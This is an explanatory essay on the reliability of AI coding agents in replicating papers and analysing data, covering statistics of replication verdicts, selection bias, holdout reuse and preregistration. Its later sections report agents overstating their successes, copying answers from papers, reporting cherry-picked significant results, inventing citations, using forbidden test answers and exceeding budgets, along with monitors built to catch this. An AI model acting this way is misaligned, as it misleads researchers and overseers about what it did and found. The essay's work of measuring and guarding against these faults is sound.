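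Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so more computing time would not have helped much. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rewrote the method but checked none of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, it ran the wrong experiment.

A much larger effort took place in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to use coding agents to replicate papers from ICML, another leading conference. Its instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required an independent attempt even when a paper came without code. An agent that ran a reduced experiment had to label it "toy" and explain why the full one wasn't feasible.

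Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. They counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the claimed falsifications.

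### What a verdict is worth

Suppose that 70% of the claims in some field are true, and that an agent reproduces 60% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| False claims | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Share that are true | 97% | 50% | 70% |

A success raises the probability that the claim is true from 70% to about 97%, while a failure lowers it only to about 50%. In general, if a share p of claims is true and the agent reproduces a share a of the true ones and b of the false ones, then

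P(true | reproduced) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

P(true | not reproduced) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

What a failure is worth depends heavily on how good the agent is at reproducing true claims. Keeping the other two numbers the same gives:

| True claims the agent reproduces | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 88% | 68% |
| 60% | 97% | 50% |
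| 95% | 98% | 11% |

A weak agent's failure to replicate a result is hardly evidence against it. A researcher who gives an agent a paper without code and treats its failure as a refutation is making a serious mistake, unless the agent usually succeeds at replicating such papers.

The value of a success depends more on the assumed 5% rate at which false claims pass, which may be too low if the agent can see the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten questions that couldn't be answered by rerunning the code because necessary data or code was missing. Without the paper, Claude Code correctly identified them as unanswerable every time. With the paper, it did so only 63% of the time, and otherwise tended to copy the expected number from the text. If false claims also passed 37% of the time, a success would raise the probability that a claim is true only to 79%. Ten questions about missing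 materials can't establish the rate for false claims, but they are a good reason to remove the results from the paper before giving it to the agent, as Kim and colleagues did.

The calculation also assumes that someone other than the agent decides what counts as a success. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the agents reported 128 successes and the grader confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes when the grader confirmed 10, and another claimed 19 when the grader confirmed 27. An agent's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents that were right 93% of the time reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

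### Separating bugs from false claims

Suppose a paper reports that a new way of cropping pictures raises the classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to 95.0%, and the agent gets 94.4% both with and without it. These scores could mean that the cropping doesn't help, or that the agent's program never applies it, like the program in the dashcam study that ignored the choice of loss function.

Missing details can make a replication fail even when neither the claim nor the agent's code is wrong. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 numbers from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. Both agents matched the numbers when they had the original code. When they had only the description of the methods, they almost never got the exact figures, but got the direction and statistical significance right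 for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of them.

Much of the difference came from four choices not described in the study's text, such as how to treat a code that marks a missing income and which country to leave out as the baseline. The agents had to guess, and their guesses varied between runs. The published table also contained a misprint, so even a perfect rerun differed from it in one place.

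Salunkhe and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. In 76 of their runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. No human had repeated those experiments on the same computers, so they can't tell whether these results came from the agents' mistakes, ordinary variation between seeds and hardware, or errors in the papers.

A *positive control* helps to separate these cases. It is a known result that the agent must reproduce with the same program before testing the new claim. For the cropping experiment, the agent might first reproduce the standard accuracy of 94.4% and then a well-established gain from another change to the pictures. If it can't, its failure to find a benefit from the new cropping isn't evidence that the cropping doesn't help.

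In the earlier example, a control can make a failed replication stronger evidence against a claim. Suppose the agent reproduces 60% of true claims because its program works 60% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, and that a working program always passes the control while a broken one passes 20% of the time. Then 680 of the 1,000 attempts pass. Among those, 56 true claims and about 194 false ones fail to reproduce, so the probability that a claim is true after a failure is 22%, compared with 50% without the control. The other 320 attempts fail the control, so the right verdict for them is "inconclusive", and the probability stays at 70%.

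The control has to run the code that the claim depends on. Reproducing the standard accuracy shows that the data, training and scoring work, but the new cropping code may still have a bug. To check that code, the agent can compare intermediate results with those the paper reports, or output a few cropped images for someone to inspect.

Salunkhe and colleagues describe something similar in their successful runs. When the agent had to rebuild part of a method, it checked that part against a number in the paper before starting the full run. Small trial runs were only slightly more common among successes (45 of 73) than among failures (148 of 299), which makes sense because such trials mostly show that the program runs. Neither finding comes from an experiment that assigned checks at random, and papers that are easier to replicate may also be easier to check.

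A number from the paper is a weaker check than a positive control because it may be wrong. Ideally, a human picks a result that other groups have confirmed and writes it into the protocol with a tolerance.

### Forty agent runs on one question

When an agent analyzes the data afresh, there may be no single correct program to compare its code with. Social scientists study this problem with many-analyst projects, in which separate teams answer the same question from the same data. In one project, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

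In June 2026 Alizadeh and colleagues gave this question to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent did 20 runs, with no memory carried between them. In each run, the agent planned the study, wrote the code, fitted the statistical models and wrote a conclusion. For most comparisons, the researchers used a random sample of 20 human teams.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
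|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Models that found no clear effect | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Conclusions that supported the claim | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Typical similarity between two models | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The last row shows the share of analytic choices that two models have in common, out of all the choices either one makes. It is the median over every pair of models in a group, including pairs from the same run. By this measure, Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the humans', while Codex's were much more alike.

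On most outcomes, the agents' estimates were also close to the humans'. This is fairly good evidence that agents can analyze data in different ways and still reach sensible answers, although it covers only one question in one field.

Other measures show less variety among the agents' runs. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as the 2014 study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Only one or two of each agent's 20 runs included Eastern Europe, compared with a quarter of the human teams. The largest group of identical models had 18 members for Claude Code, 17 for Codex and only 3 for the human teams.

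The two agents also resembled each other (0.55) more than either resembled the humans (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). When the agents combined the survey questions into a single scale, both their estimates differed from the humans' in the same direction. Adding an agent from a second company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

The wording of the task can also push runs toward the same conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fit the claim, the number of Claude Code runs supporting it rose from 2 to 18, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose from 3 to 5. Someone who saw only that 18 of 20 runs agreed might take the agreement as strong evidence for the claim, when it mostly reflected the instructions.

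### Why ten runs are not ten replications

An agent may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way in all ten runs of a replication. Averaging the runs won't correct that mistake, because it only removes errors that differ between runs.

Suppose each run's estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ. The variance of the average over n runs is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

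With independent runs, the variance of the average would be σ² divided by the number of runs. The n correlated runs are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For example, ten runs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation ρ | 10 runs are worth | 100 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
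| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many runs the researcher pays for, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones.

Correlation between runs matters most when someone counts failures. In the earlier example, one failure lowered the probability of a true claim from 70% to 50%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 1 in 2,500. If all ten runs failed because of the same mistake, they would count as one failure, and the probability would still be 50%. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as roughly 1.8 independent failures, and the probability would be about 33%.

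The similarity scores in the many-analyst study are not values of ρ, because two analyses can use different models and still share a mistaken assumption about the data. Repeated runs of one replication can't be used to estimate ρ either, because the spread between runs reflects only the errors that differ. Ten runs that agree closely may all be right or may share a large error.

To estimate ρ, a researcher runs the agent several times on each of a set of claims already known to be true or false. The researcher then measures how much of the variation in the agent's errors lies between claims rather than between runs on the same claim. ρ is high if the agent tends to fail every time on some true claims and succeed every time on others.

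A few repeated runs are usually still enough to show how much a result depends on the agent's path. At a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the tenth run raises the effective number of independent runs only from 1.80 to 1.82. The money would probably be better spent on a different model, a positive control, or an hour of a researcher's time to settle the choices the paper left open.

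## Choosing the best of many runs

An agent can follow its protocol exactly and still mislead by reporting its best run. The best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, and the effect of luck tends to grow with the number of runs the agent can choose from.

### How much the winner overstates

Suppose an agent tries 100 configurations of the image classifier that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 94.4%. Chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If this noise follows a normal distribution, a single score stays less than t standard deviations above the truth with probability Φ(t), and all 100 scores do so with probability

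Φ(t)¹⁰⁰

Φ(t)¹⁰⁰ equals one half at t = 2.46, since Φ(2.46) is about 0.993 and 0.993¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. The winner therefore has an even chance of looking at least 1.23 points better than it is. The average overstatement is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard deviations or 1.25 points, so the agent would typically report about 95.7%.

| Equally good configurations | Average overstatement of the winner |
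|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 points |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |
| 10,000 | 1.93 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of runs but in direct proportion to the noise. Averaging five seeds for each configuration reduces the noise to 0.22 points and the bias among 100 configurations to 0.56.

Real configurations do differ. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the share of the winner's lead over the average configuration that is real is, on average,

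τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this share is a fifth. The winner of 100 configurations would score 1.4 points above average but be only about 0.28 points better. Choosing it is still sensible, because no other configuration has a higher expected accuracy, but its score is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

Retraining the winning configuration with new seeds removes the part of the bias that comes from lucky training runs, as it did for Jain and Linares' docking network. Checking whether the winner merely suited the search data requires data held out from the search.

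### Luck in a keep-if-better loop

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps a change whenever the new score beats the best so far. Suppose that none of the agent's changes has any effect. The first change still has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, because each of the three scores is equally likely to be the highest. Over 100 useless changes, the loop keeps on average

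1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The log would show about four improvements totaling about 1.25 points, all due to luck. The blog post *vibe research* (2026) points out a step like this in a chart of an agent's progress, where the change was "random seed 42 -> 137".

The loop can also keep harmful changes. With noise of 0.5 points, a first change that lowers the true accuracy by 0.2 points has a 39% chance of beating the baseline's single score. If it does, later changes build on it.

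A lucky record also makes real improvements harder to find. At the start of the search, a change that truly adds 0.5 points has a 76% chance of beating the baseline. After 100 useless changes, the record is about 1.25 points too high, and the same improvement has only a 7% chance of beating it. An agent that has stopped making progress may have run out of ideas, or it may be comparing good ideas with a record too inflated by luck for them to beat reliably.

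Both problems shrink if the protocol requires the agent to rerun the current best with new seeds and use the average as the score to beat. Promising candidates need extra seeds too. If the agent retests only those that beat the average by more than one standard deviation, it will retest about 16 of every 100 useless changes.

### Twenty tests

The same problem affects statistical tests. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive is

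1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Even without bad intentions, the agent might look at several outcomes, then at men and women separately, and report the comparison that stood out.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Holm's method, which is slightly more lenient, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Both methods require a full count of the tests, including those the agent tried and abandoned. They also assume that someone fixed the list of tests before seeing the data, which isn't true when an agent chooses each test based on the result of the last one.

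### Reusing a holdout

A researcher who keeps consulting a holdout turns it into search data, as Shin warned. The damage can go well beyond one lucky winner. Suppose an agent has to sort 10,000 holdout pictures into two equally common classes and never looks at them. It submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote over the results. For k sets of guesses and n pictures, the vote's expected accuracy on the holdout is approximately

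Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

Here that comes to 60%, and with 10,000 sets it would be 79%. Accuracy on new pictures would still be 50%. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on contest leaderboards in 2015. A loop that keeps whatever raises its holdout score does a weaker version of the same thing by accident.

Also in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which limits how much each answer reveals. The agent submits a model to a program that has access to both the search data and the holdout:

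1. The program computes the model's score on each set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns only the search score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with a little noise and deducts one from a fixed allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.5 points, if a model scores 95.0% on the search data and 94.8% on the holdout, the agent receives the answer 95.0% and learns only that the model hasn't overfitted much. If a model scores 97.0% on the search data and 94.5% on the holdout, the agent receives 94.5% with a little noise added. The noise limits how much any single holdout picture can influence the answers, which makes it hard for the agent to tailor a model to the holdout.

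The method suits agents because an evaluator can apply it automatically, but its guarantee needs a large holdout. On a small one, noise would hide the differences that matter. The method would therefore do little for Shin's 36 quarters of forecasts, where the simplest rule is to look at the holdout only once.

### The evidence from Kaggle

People have reused test sets for years with less damage than this theory allows. In Kaggle's machine learning contests, entrants repeatedly submit predictions. Kaggle scores them on one part of the test data during the contest and on another part, hidden until the end, for the final ranking. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

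Benjamin Recht's group reached a similar conclusion about CIFAR-10 in the same year. They collected new test pictures using the original procedure, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. But models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new pictures were harder, not because researchers had overfitted the old ones.

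This is partly because luck has little effect on scores from large test sets. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, the standard error from 10,000 test pictures is 0.24 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good models would score about 0.6 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 10,000 models about 0.9. The actual bias is often smaller, because similar models tend to misclassify the same pictures, so luck tends to raise or lower their scores together.

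This should carry over to agents that run thousands of trials on a large test set and look for large gains. But with only 500 test pictures, the standard error is 1.06 points, and the best of 10,000 equally good models would score about 4 points too high. Kaggle also limits entrants to a few submissions a day, so they make most of their choices using other data, while an autoresearch agent judges every run on the same validation text.

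Bias also matters more when the claimed effect is small. A bias of 0.6 points hardly affects someone who wants a classifier with about 94% accuracy, but it can reverse the result of an ablation in which the component adds 0.3 points. The Kaggle results also don't measure the effect of lucky training runs, because each entry is a fixed set of predictions.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

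Choosing among significance tests is riskier still. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often it misleads agents. They simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an employment program with 2,000 participants, a randomly chosen half of whom entered the program. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them.

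The agents received a description of the data and a standard analysis method, but could choose the outcome, the follow-up, the group of participants and the control variables. According to the prompt, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The prompt also included a request to discuss the exploratory nature of the result.

| Agent | Main findings with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests counted in those reports (median) | Share of those reports whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
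|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% |

All of these findings were false. The tests themselves were sound, and the errors came from choosing which test to report. When Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs that agents had written in a companion simulation and ran them on fresh data with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4 to 6% of the time.

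The number of tests doesn't explain the differences between the agents. Opus counted about four times as many tests as Luna but reported far fewer significant findings. It was also more candid. In the opening of about half its significant reports, it said that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. The 54% therefore overstates how often Opus would mislead someone who reads the first paragraph, but it is a fair measure for a pipeline that collects only p-values.

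Real data gave much the same result. The researchers took data from three published studies and assigned a fake treatment at random, so any effect had to be due to chance. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

Such findings are hard to catch by reading the analysis. Another test used data on fast-food restaurants from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. Two stronger models judged 99.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically sound, but Luna was 2 to 12.6 times as likely to choose a given measure of employment, or to include or omit controls for the restaurant chain, when that option gave the most significant result.

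### Replaying the agent

No one can rerun a human researcher with the memory of the first attempt erased. An agent can start again from the same prompt, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much its choice depended on the result:

1. The agent analyzes the full data and reports an analysis with a p-value, u. It also saves the code for that analysis.
2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. It sorts them into *favorable* subsamples, where the analysis gives a p-value of u or less, and *unfavorable* ones, where it gives a higher p-value.
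3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each, and carry out the whole task from scratch.
4. Each copy writes down its statistical model and null hypothesis. Only then does it see the original agent's description and judge whether the two match.

If the agent picks the same analysis equally often on favorable and unfavorable subsamples, its choice didn't depend on how good the result looked, and the p-value doesn't need correcting. If it picks the analysis more often on favorable subsamples, the p-value is too low.

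The *selection multiplier*, λ, measures by how much:

λ = P(agent picks the analysis, given a p-value of u or less) / P(agent picks the analysis)

The corrected p-value is u × λ. This follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of u or less with probability u. Among the datasets on which the agent picks this analysis, the probability is therefore

P(p-value ≤ u, given that the agent picks it) = u × P(picks it, given p-value ≤ u) / P(picks it)

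This is the chance of a result at least this good, allowing for the agent's habits. In practice, it comes from two frequencies. If the agent picks the analysis on a share a₁ of favorable subsamples and a share a₀ of unfavorable ones, then

corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

One of the study's examples uses the survey data on immigration and support for social policy. A fictional think tank asked Luna to lead with "the most compelling finding". Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed, with p = 0.0123, because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In the replays, Luna picked that analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones. This gives λ = 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding remains statistically significant.

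Other findings hold up less well. In the simulated employment trials, the median multiplier was 19 among the analyses for which the researchers could estimate one, so a p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. Luna picked its original analysis again on 10% of favorable subsamples, but on only 0.3% of unfavorable ones.

In these tests, the correction reduced the share of false findings that counted as significant from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated data, and from 97% to 5.9% on the data with fake treatments. The researchers also gave agents a known rule for switching analyses, so that the correct p-value could be computed exactly. The replays changed a p-value of 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact value of 0.350.

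### What the correction assumes and costs

The method rests on several assumptions, and some of them will often fail:

- The human wrote the prompt without having seen the data and gave no feedback during the analysis.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or countries, which rules out time series.
- The test would be valid if someone had chosen it in advance.
- The agent has a reasonable chance of picking the same analysis again.
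- The result influences the agent's choice on a small subsample about as much as on the full data.
- The agent describes its own analysis accurately and recognizes a match.

The hardest assumption to check is that an agent searches the same way on a small subsample as on the full data. The replays on simulated data used only 200 of the 2,000 participants, which may have changed how the agent searched, and running more replays would not reveal this. The method also requires some replays to pick the original analysis, which does not always happen when the prompt is vague. For 19 of 99 simulated datasets, none of the 640 replays picked it, so there was no estimate.

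Those 640 replays produced a single p-value, and the minimum-wage example took 3,000. An overnight search repeated 640 times in sequence would take almost two years. For training experiments, retraining the winner with new seeds and scoring it on a holdout usually takes much less compute. Replay makes more sense when an analysis takes minutes and nobody can collect new data, as with historical records.

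The correction also misses some real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the simulation with a program that did raise employment:

| True rise in employment | Detected by a test planned in advance | Detected by the agent's analysis after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 50% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 88% |

Anyone who knows which outcome matters should therefore fix it in the protocol. If nobody knows, the agent can explore one half of the data and test its chosen finding on the other half. A rough calculation suggests that, if the agent picks employment, the test on the second half would detect the two effects about 50% and 86% of the time. With the replay correction, the detection rates were 56% and 89% when the agent picked an outcome with a real effect. Splitting the data has slightly less power but needs only one run of the agent, so it will often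 be the better choice. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting restricts the agent's flexibility, and that is a serious drawback when there is little data.

### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often correct for multiple testing without being asked. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a correction to nearly all of their significant main findings, while Luna did so for 58%. But the agents rarely gave the corrected value at the start of the report, doing so for only 7 to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the agent.

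The corrections also depend on how many tests an agent ran. In the minimum-wage example, Sol counted 26 specifications, and its Holm correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Sol was replayed on subsamples, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194. The list of 26 was also incomplete, since at least a quarter of the replays settled on an analysis outside it. Correcting for every analysis that any replay chose would have meant 129 tests and a p-value of 1, while the replay method gave 0.053.

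The human could solve part of the problem by putting a fixed list of permitted outcomes, groups and controls in the protocol. Ordinary code can then correct for the whole list, whatever the agent ran. But the resulting test may be stricter than the agent's behavior warrants, and the agent can't add a good idea that nobody listed.

### How the wording of the request matters

Agents that refuse to cheat may still search for significant results if the request sounds legitimate. In February 2026, Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford reported 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex reanalyzed four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused when openly asked for a significant result, calling it misconduct. But they searched through many specifications and reported the largest effects when asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates, which the prompt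 presented as a way to report uncertainty.

The prompt can also change a conclusion without changing the analysis much, as it did when Claude Code was instructed to select results that fit the claim about immigration. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) traces the change to the last step. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were clearly negative, as the claim predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, so a reader who checked only the estimates would have seen little wrong. For Codex, the share rose from 23% to 25%, and none of the runs loosened its threshold for significance.

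Agents showed a similar weakness in replications. When Alizadeh and colleagues added wording that favored a particular result, the agents' overall accuracy at reproducing published findings held steady or improved. But some findings could not be reproduced because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. On those tasks, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

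Results like these may not hold for newer models. Jiacheng Miao and colleagues found that agents given pro- or anti-immigration personas tended to produce estimates that matched the persona's views. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but found no sign of it in Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Luna still selected heavily when asked for a compelling finding. Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant result in 97% of its minimum-wage replays, where its multiplier was 1.00, but it reported a significant finding for 74% of the simulated trials. A model's good behavior on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

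A researcher can at least avoid requests that encourage selective reporting. The instruction "Estimate the effect on employment after 12 months and report it whatever it is" leaves much less room for selection than a request for the most interesting result.

### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means publicly committing to a hypothesis and an analysis plan before collecting data. It spread through psychology after a large replication project in 2015 found significant results in only 36% of its replications, compared with 97% of the original studies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes extending it to studies that use agents as experimental subjects, for example to test whether they share human biases.

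Such studies are easy to steer toward a desired result because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rules for outliers, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could truthfully report "consistent" anchoring in three different models by choosing the right three. The simulation shows how much researchers could change the finding by selecting results, but not how often they do so.

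In Vaccaro's template, researchers give the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for handling retries and refusals. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since someone who registers the fifteenth version of a prompt may have picked it because it gave the expected result.

But disclosure relies on honesty. A researcher could secretly run the whole study before registering it, which would be slow and expensive with human subjects but takes an afternoon with a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect analyses that rely on language models, and proposes registering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. No one can tune a prompt on an unreleased model, although a prompt tuned on its predecessor may still have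 the same effect.

When the agent is the analyst instead of the subject, the protocol can require it to plan the analysis before it sees the data. The agent first receives only the codebook, which describes the variables. It then writes its plan and analysis code, and can test the code on made-up data. A program stores the plan with a timestamp and then releases the real data. If the dataset is well known, the agent may remember published results from its training, so new data are safer. The agent can still explore afterwards, as long as the report labels those findings as exploratory and the team tests the promising ones on data the agent hasn't seen.

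## When agents break the rules or exploit the metric

Some agents report their luckiest run, which may not violate any instruction. Others train on the test answers, exceed their budget or score well without doing the task. These faults affect the result in different ways, though people often call them all cheating or reward hacking.

### Three faults with different effects

| Fault | Example with the image classifier | Effect on the result |
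|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | The agent trains for two nights when the protocol allows one | The accuracy is real, but the comparison with other methods is unfair |
| Exploiting a flaw in the metric | The evaluator ignores unlabeled pictures, so the agent leaves the hard ones unlabeled | The score rises, but the classifier is no better |
| Letting test data shape the method | The agent scores every version on the holdout and keeps the best | The classifier may be better, but its holdout score is too high |

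One action can involve more than one of these faults. Training on the holdout inflates the score whether or not the protocol forbids it.

The rules given to agents don't always forbid exactly what would spoil a measurement. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviewed its old evaluations and found problems in its instructions. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI had never told agents not to look up the answers to its hacking puzzles online, so an agent could spoil that test without breaking a rule. In another test, agents had to attack a server through a particular vulnerability and weren't allowed to look up any further information about it. The evaluators thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, so an agent could break this rule without spoiling the test.

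CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of how the rules were worded or what the model understood. That definition suits someone who wants to know what a score measures, but anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended also needs to know how often it ignores instructions.

Code can enforce a budget or keep the holdout on another machine, as some of the locked protocols do. It is harder to stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the metric, because the human usually hasn't noticed the flaw.

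### Three hundred runs without enforcement

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, looked for these faults and others in 300 trajectories. They gave the same 50 tasks to six combinations of agent software and language model, with models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K3. Ten tasks came from MLE-Bench, a collection of past Kaggle contests, and ten asked for mathematical constructions, such as a tight packing of hexagons. The other 30 were open-ended research projects based on recent conference papers. The contest and mathematics tasks, which the paper calls "metric-guided", are the closest to work under a fixed protocol because they came with an evaluator.

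The researchers deliberately left the limits unenforced, which made violations easy to observe. The instructions gave agents 24 hours, but a run could continue for 48 and use an extra GPU. Agents could also open a private folder containing the answers to the MLE-Bench test questions, though they were told not to use the answers to develop the method. The results therefore describe how agents behave when rules are stated but not enforced. A protocol that blocks access to the answers should have far fewer violations of this kind.

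Agents exploited the test data or the evaluator in 58 of the 120 metric-guided runs (48.3%). They did so in 53 of the 60 MLE-Bench runs (88%) but only 5 of the 60 runs on mathematical tasks (8%). The tasks themselves probably explain much of the difference, because a mathematical construction has no answer file to copy and the evaluator recomputes its value from scratch.

The 88% figure from Siow and colleagues counts agents that repeatedly adapted their method to test results as well as those that opened the answer file. But the agents were given an evaluator whose feedback was meant to guide improvement, so one that repeatedly submitted predictions and kept whatever scored better could count as a violator. Autoresearch does much the same with its validation text by design. Separate search data and a holdout would have given the agents a legitimate way to improve.

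The study found 3,964 violations in total, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs (99.7%). But its 14 violation types also include faults such as invented citations and exaggerated novelty. The two most common types, misdescribing the work and overstating its contribution, account for 57.6% of all violations. The 99.7% figure therefore reflects how agents write reports much more than how they run experiments.

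### How the violations were detected

Two agents examined each trajectory. The first, running on GLM-5.3, read it segment by segment, kept notes on the goals, constraints and results, and proposed violations, citing the relevant lines. The second, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, checked each proposal, searched for violations the first had missed, and classified the violations by type. Ordinary code made sure that the first agent covered every segment and that the cited lines existed.

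To test this detector, 17 AI researchers annotated 60 other trajectories, which averaged about 800 steps. The detector found 83.3% of the violations the experts marked, and 87.1% of its findings matched an expert's. When the type of violation also had to match, these figures fell to 71.7% and 73.4%.

This is good evidence that the detector applies the study's definitions much as experts do. It doesn't show whether the definitions are right, because the experts used them too. The detector's results also depend heavily on the choice of model. With the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna as the second agent, it found only 54% of the marked violations, so it would have reported considerably fewer in the same 300 trajectories.

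### Correcting agents during the run

Siow and colleagues also tried to correct agents while they worked. They repeated 20 of the tasks with three of the six combinations, giving 60 new runs to compare with the originals. A monitoring agent read the record of each run as it was written, and a program passed the monitor's objections to the working agent at the next opportunity. When the working agent tried to finish, the program kept the session open until the monitor had read the rest of the record, then gave the agent a limited chance to make corrections before the session ended.

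With intervention, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4, or by 36.8%. There were 328 fewer violations in total, and invented citations, misrepresented citations and misdescribed work accounted for 198 of the 328. An agent can correct these in the last hour, but if it has tuned its method to the test answers, it can't undo this by rewriting the report and would have to start again with fresh test data. Intervention is therefore probably a better remedy for bad reporting than for the faults in the table above.

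In 8 of the 60 pairs, the run with intervention had more violations than the original. The monitor, which worked without a second agent and without access to the run's outcome, had missed 85% of the violations left in those eight runs. Only 4.5% were violations that the agent received an objection to but didn't fully fix. The monitor used the same language model as the first agent in the final count, so the two may miss the same violations, and the true reduction may be smaller than 36.8%.

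### Rules with a penalty

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a particular benchmark. The model had previously learned only to continue text. The agent could use the internet and choose any method, but it wasn't allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluator or start from a different model. Another agent then inspected the code for forbidden data and models. If it found a violation, the run received the original model's score.

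Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score despite the penalties, but it also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs (14%). Eight of them came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. If each flag belongs to a different run, 67% of its HumanEval runs were flagged, compared with 6% of its other runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

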